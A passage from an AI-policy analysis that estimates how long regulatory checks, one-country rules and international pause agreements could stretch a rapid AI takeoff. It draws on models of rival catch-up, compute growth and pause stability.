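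Exemptions could undo much of the effect of safety requirements. Genentech's method of making insulin, for example, was exempt from the NIH's containment rules, which undid much of their effect. Similarly, if the law did not count an approved model with better tools as a new model, an AI company might speed up its research by adding those tools without another check.

### Whether the check would last

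A check can't add more delay than the government is willing to accept before dropping it. The delay gained is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

D = min((k − 1) × T, L)

Here k is the slowdown factor, T is the length of the takeoff at full speed, and L is the longest delay the government will accept before dropping the rule. For a 12-month takeoff and a factor of 2, the rule would add 12 months. If the government drops the rule once the delay reaches six months, the rule would add only six.

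L is the number of months of progress lost, which is different from how long the law stays in force. A rule that halves the speed of research delays progress by half a month for every month it is in force. If the government repeals it after a year, L is six months.

Competition from rival countries is the most likely reason for a government to give up its safety requirements. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation doesn't always drive the best research elsewhere. Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective, which the paper attributes to the West's stronger medical research. It also notes that only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. These cases suggest that a country with strict rules doesn't always lose its lead, but they are weak evidence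 about a takeoff, in which China might start only months behind.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models that situation. The rival begins six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the rival takes 12 months to catch up. Gan chose the model's inputs to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year, so the 12-month result doesn't confirm that estimate. The model is more informative about how the catch-up time changes when an input changes. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader but still started six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

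The check also has to begin at the right time. According to the AI Futures Project, slowing companies down before AI can fully automate coding would postpone the takeoff but lengthen it less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead considers bringing the start of the takeoff forward. If researchers found more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would remain to cause rapid acceleration later. That might lengthen the takeoff even without a check, but the world would have less time to prepare for it.

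### Four cases

The table combines the limit on delay with the range of 1.8 to 2.6. It uses a limit of 12 months for a rival that is a year from catching up, and 4.4 months for one that is close behind.

| Case | Longest delay the check can survive | 12-month takeoff becomes | 18-month takeoff becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release check only | Irrelevant, since internal research continues | 12 months | 18 months |
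| Development check in one country | 12 months | 22–24 months | 30 months |
| Development check in one country, with rivals close behind | 4.4 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| Development check under an agreement that includes the main rivals | No limit during the takeoff | 22–31 months | 32–46 months |

Once a check covers internal research, the result depends most on how long the check can last. An 18-month takeoff becomes 22 months if rivals are close behind and 32 to 46 months if they accept the same rule. In the one-country case, any slowdown factor above 1.67 gives 30 months, so it doesn't matter whether the right figure from the drug industry is 1.8 or 2.6. The factor matters more if the check is mild. A factor of 1.3 would add about four months to the shorter takeoff and five to the longer one, a delay a government could accept even if its lead over rivals were only slightly longer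 than that.

The value of a delay also depends on more than its length. In Gan's simulations with a rival that keeps racing, capping monthly risk or allowing only older models in research makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe more likely overall. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the rival catch up when the systems are most dangerous. This weakens the case for concentrating delay in the last generations, unless the rival slows down too.

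The agreement in the last row is the hardest to bring about. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that rules meant to slow the fastest part of a takeoff would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they might simply help the countries that ignored them. The AI Futures Project would rely on auditors at home, but for an international agreement it wants stronger tools, such as hardware that monitors network traffic in data centres.

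Even a successful agreement might not last. Both countries keep adding computing power during a pause, so as it goes on, a country that cheats can overtake the paused frontier sooner, and the other has less time to notice and respond. Deterring cheating therefore requires more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. Gan calculates that in his main example both sides have reason to maintain a pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement isn't worth making.

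A complete pause that collapsed after 18.9 months could stretch an 18-month takeoff to at most 37 months. A check that only slowed research would add less delay over the same period. Gan's exact dates depend on assumptions about what each government values, so they are less reliable than the general point that growing computing power makes a pause harder to maintain.

### Comparison with other estimates

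Nobody seems to have published an estimate that converts the record of approval rules into a slowdown factor for an AI takeoff. Alexander's figure of 1 to 2 percent is the closest, but it is based on the cost of testing and applies to much lighter rules.

In Gan's work on risk ceilings, an 18-month takeoff could last up to 30 months, the same as in the one-country case above. Both figures take the 12-month limit from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is little evidence for either. With the extra year, Gan calculates, a company could spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow its original development path a year late. By then it would have four times as much computing power, so development would need only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest could go to safety.

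In Gan's example, this plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. Twelve months is enough to keep the risk under the ceiling only if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes.

Bostrom calculates how long it would be worth delaying AI to make it safer. He does not estimate how much delay safety rules would cause. He considers only people alive now, who gain from safer AI but may die of disease while they wait for the medicines it could produce. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the first systems with full human-level abilities exist, because researchers can then study the systems themselves. In his model, very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly rapid progress, and the best pause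 is often between a few months and a few years. Counting future generations could justify a much longer wait.

By that standard, the 10 to 12 months from a development check in one country could be valuable, provided they came after such systems existed and companies used the time for safety research. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. He points out that, unlike a fixed delay, a check whose length depends on test results can let a system through quickly if it looks safe and hold it back if it doesn't. This only works if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.
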